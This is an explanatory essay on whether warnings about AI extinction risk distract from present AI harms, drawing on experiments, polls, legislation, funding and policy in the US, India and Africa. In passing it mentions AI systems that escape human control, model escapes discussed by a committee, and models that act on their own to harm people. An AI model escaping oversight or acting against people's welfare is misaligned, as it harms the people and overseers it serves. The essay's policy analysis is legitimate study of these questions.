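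The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, answered that a decade of such talk had mainly made AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is dangerous too. Marcus accepts that many of the warnings are sincere, which makes his version of the argument more plausible than Bender's, because a sincere warning can still help the company that employs the person giving it.

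*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a further danger, that people will tolerate present harms for the sake of averting an apocalypse. It also argues that governments waste money and attention on controls for superhuman systems, because nobody can design such controls before the systems exist.

The opposite charge is that everyday issues displace preparation for disaster. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the journal failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. Because extinction is irreversible, there is good reason to put some resources into preparing for it even if it is unlikely, but that doesn't settle how much to take from other problems. AI catastrophe also competes for attention with other catastrophic threats, such as climate change and nuclear weapons. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found five speakers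 who wanted to put those threats first and four who used the crowding-out argument.

### Three experiments with news headlines

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and nobody took part in more than one.

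One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

In the first study, participants then judged whether AI would cause, or could cause, each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this "capability" question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three questions.

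The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. When many are tested, some can look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
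| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, but didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the first study, the headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. That fits the argument in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one fear about AI tends to strengthen another. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, though they expected the impact of both to be about equally large.

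The main evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The fall did not recur in the third study, where the figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall among Americans is unlikely. But half of the second study's participants were British, and each rated only one statement of each kind, while participants in the third study rated all the statements. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

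The experiments also tested very limited exposure. Participants read five headlines once, whereas in the weeks after Coxon's resignation the same warning was on every news programme. More importantly, participants didn't have to choose between harms, so they could rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

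### Why budgets and legislatures are different

Suppose a foundation with $10 million a year for work on AI moves $4 million from studying biased hiring software to studying engineered pandemics. The public may be just as worried about biased hiring, but the researchers who study it have lost that money. Similarly, a committee that uses its only free week to discuss model escapes has no time left for layoffs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

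In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) asked whether each of these institutional effects exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether efforts to address present harms suffer as a result. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives also have great influence over tobacco and energy policy, though they usually play down the risks in those industries. And in 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic harm, while signing bills on deepfakes.

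Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the crowding-out claim was largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so critics may suspect bias, but the researchers do concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

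The FRONTIER Act is a better example for the critics than anything available when that paper appeared. But displaced workers lost little beyond better statistics and forecasts, and the narrower bill, which focuses on catastrophe, seems to spare AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. Gebru and her co-authors had asked companies to document their training data, so on that point the narrower bill did less damage to everyday protections than the broader draft.

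Attention doesn't always lead to legislation, either. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 11 that warnings from Anthropic insiders had alarmed members of Congress. Six days later, no AI bill of any kind had reached the House floor. California, however, has legislated on both catastrophic risks and everyday harms.

The evidence on money is thinner. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Two years earlier, the foundation had given it $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Marcus guesses that people worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars in all, but he gives no source. None of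 these figures shows what funders would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Tracking which grants individual funders ended when they took up catastrophic risk would be more informative.

Some everyday harms may be neglected for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and academics overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it, partly because of regulation and commercial incentives. Companies work on hate speech because the law requires them to, but they have little reason to study a habit that keeps customers coming back. If that is right, ending all discussion of extinction would not lead to much more research on addiction.

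### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls suggest Americans were already worried about extinction before the warnings of September 2026. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

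Later figures look higher in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published in September, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), published in October. These figures don't establish a steady rise from 53%, because someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity can fear that it "could" happen without thinking it likely.

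Americans were still concerned about jobs after the September warnings. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll published that month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people and are also concerned about AI taking jobs. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held that view. People might think so because they fear extinction, layoffs or both, so the result is little help to a legislator choosing between those risks.

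Messages about everyday harms seem to move people to act more than warnings of catastrophe do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides.

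Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, and they hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also make a catastrophe less likely. This reverses the crowding-out argument, but the plan could easily go wrong. If voters demand protection for children, a legislature may pass a law on chatbots for teenagers without requiring anyone to test whether a model can help build a weapon. The message tests also came before September 2026, when Hubinger's post alone had 37 million views. Extinction warnings can evidently get attention, though viewing a post shows much less commitment than writing to Congress.

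### Why India and African countries draw other lines

The argument looks different in countries that use AI but don't build the most advanced models. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI risks for India, concentrating on education and lending. It derives 37 types of risk from documented cases. Some would be easy to miss in a list written in California, such as credit models that reproduce caste discrimination, or lessons that fail because a village school has a poor internet connection.

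ASTRA excludes catastrophic risks that remain "speculative in India's current deployment landscape", including superintelligent systems that escape human control. The researchers want policy to follow what AI demonstrably does in India. They worry that foreign standards would require Indian systems to pass tests designed for other societies, and that expensive audits would burden start-ups and public agencies. They also count missed benefits as a risk, because the Indian government sees AI mainly as a tool for development. By this measure, a farming app that harms nobody still fails if it helps large landowners but not smallholders with poor internet connections.

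The same demand for evidence excludes economy-wide job losses, which the researchers think nobody can yet verify in present deployments. ASTRA therefore separates documented harms from projected ones, rather than simply favouring everyday harms over catastrophes. The five million layoffs in scenario A and human extinction both count as projected. The distinction isn't perfectly consistent, since the list includes both threats to routine IT jobs and models that explain how to make harmful biological compounds.

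Under a second rule in ASTRA, something counts as a safety risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A redesigned model might refuse to help with a pathogen, but no redesign would stop an employer from preferring software to clerks. The rule is sensible for software auditors, but a government that used ASTRA's list as its whole AI policy would have no plan for unemployment or a takeover.

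In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) make nearly the opposite recommendation for Africa. They distinguish proximate risks from structural risks. Proximate risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Structural risks may grow as AI becomes more capable, and include the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Structural risks require international agreements because a national regulator can do something about a faked recording of a candidate but very little alone about a foreign company that controls the most powerful models.

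Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, and the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. Every strategy heavily emphasised development. The researchers rated attention to safety as high in Morocco and Nigeria but low in six of the 13 countries, and found that this attention was almost always to proximate risks. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and what governments do may differ from what they say in these documents.

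One explanation is that a government short of hospitals and electricity reasonably treats AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan find this incomplete, because AI-driven disinformation and surveillance have already reached Africa and its dependence on foreign technology is growing. Immediate risks have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, and politicians have a personal reason to care about deepfakes, which might target them. Iluobe and Selvan fear that other countries will set the rules for advanced AI without African governments. Only one African government belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

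Iluobe and Selvan's evidence partly supports the charge that attention to everyday harms displaces preparation for disaster. But in the six countries with low ratings, neither kind of risk gets much attention, and the hope of faster economic growth is the main thing that competes with both for attention. Iluobe and Selvan also see the two kinds of risk as complementary, because disinformation can weaken the democratic oversight that makes it harder for anyone to seize power.

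### Common measures and remaining conflicts

Researchers who study present harms often call their field AI ethics, while those who study loss of control and catastrophe call theirs AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites four ways the two groups deal with each other: confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence and "critical bridging". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) favours bridging on particular problems. It expresses doubt that the communities can or should merge, because they have different priorities and funding sources, and independent lines of research may discover more than a single shared programme would.

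The two groups have agreed on some measures from the start. Gebru and colleagues attacked the pause letter but supported its proposal for watermarks that help people recognize synthetic media, and they also wanted builders to be accountable for what their products do. On the safety side, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. In September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", which either group could support.

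The two concerns can compete when legislators decide what to test for. The FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports deal with catastrophic risk, so an auditor who spends a month at a company checking whether its model helps with pathogens need not check whether it rejects job applicants because of their names. Adding that second check would probably cost much less than setting up a separate audit system, because the auditor already has access to the model and the staff. But if a fixed audit budget had to cover 30 more kinds of harm, the pathogen tests might become superficial.

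The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered something to both sides, but it also banned state laws about AI development for three years. Someone who mainly fears extinction might accept that ban in return for strong federal rules on frontier models. The trade was much worse for a group that relies on state laws against biased or secretive AI. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban removes much of this conflict, but it leaves campaigners for displaced workers with little reason to spend time supporting the bill.
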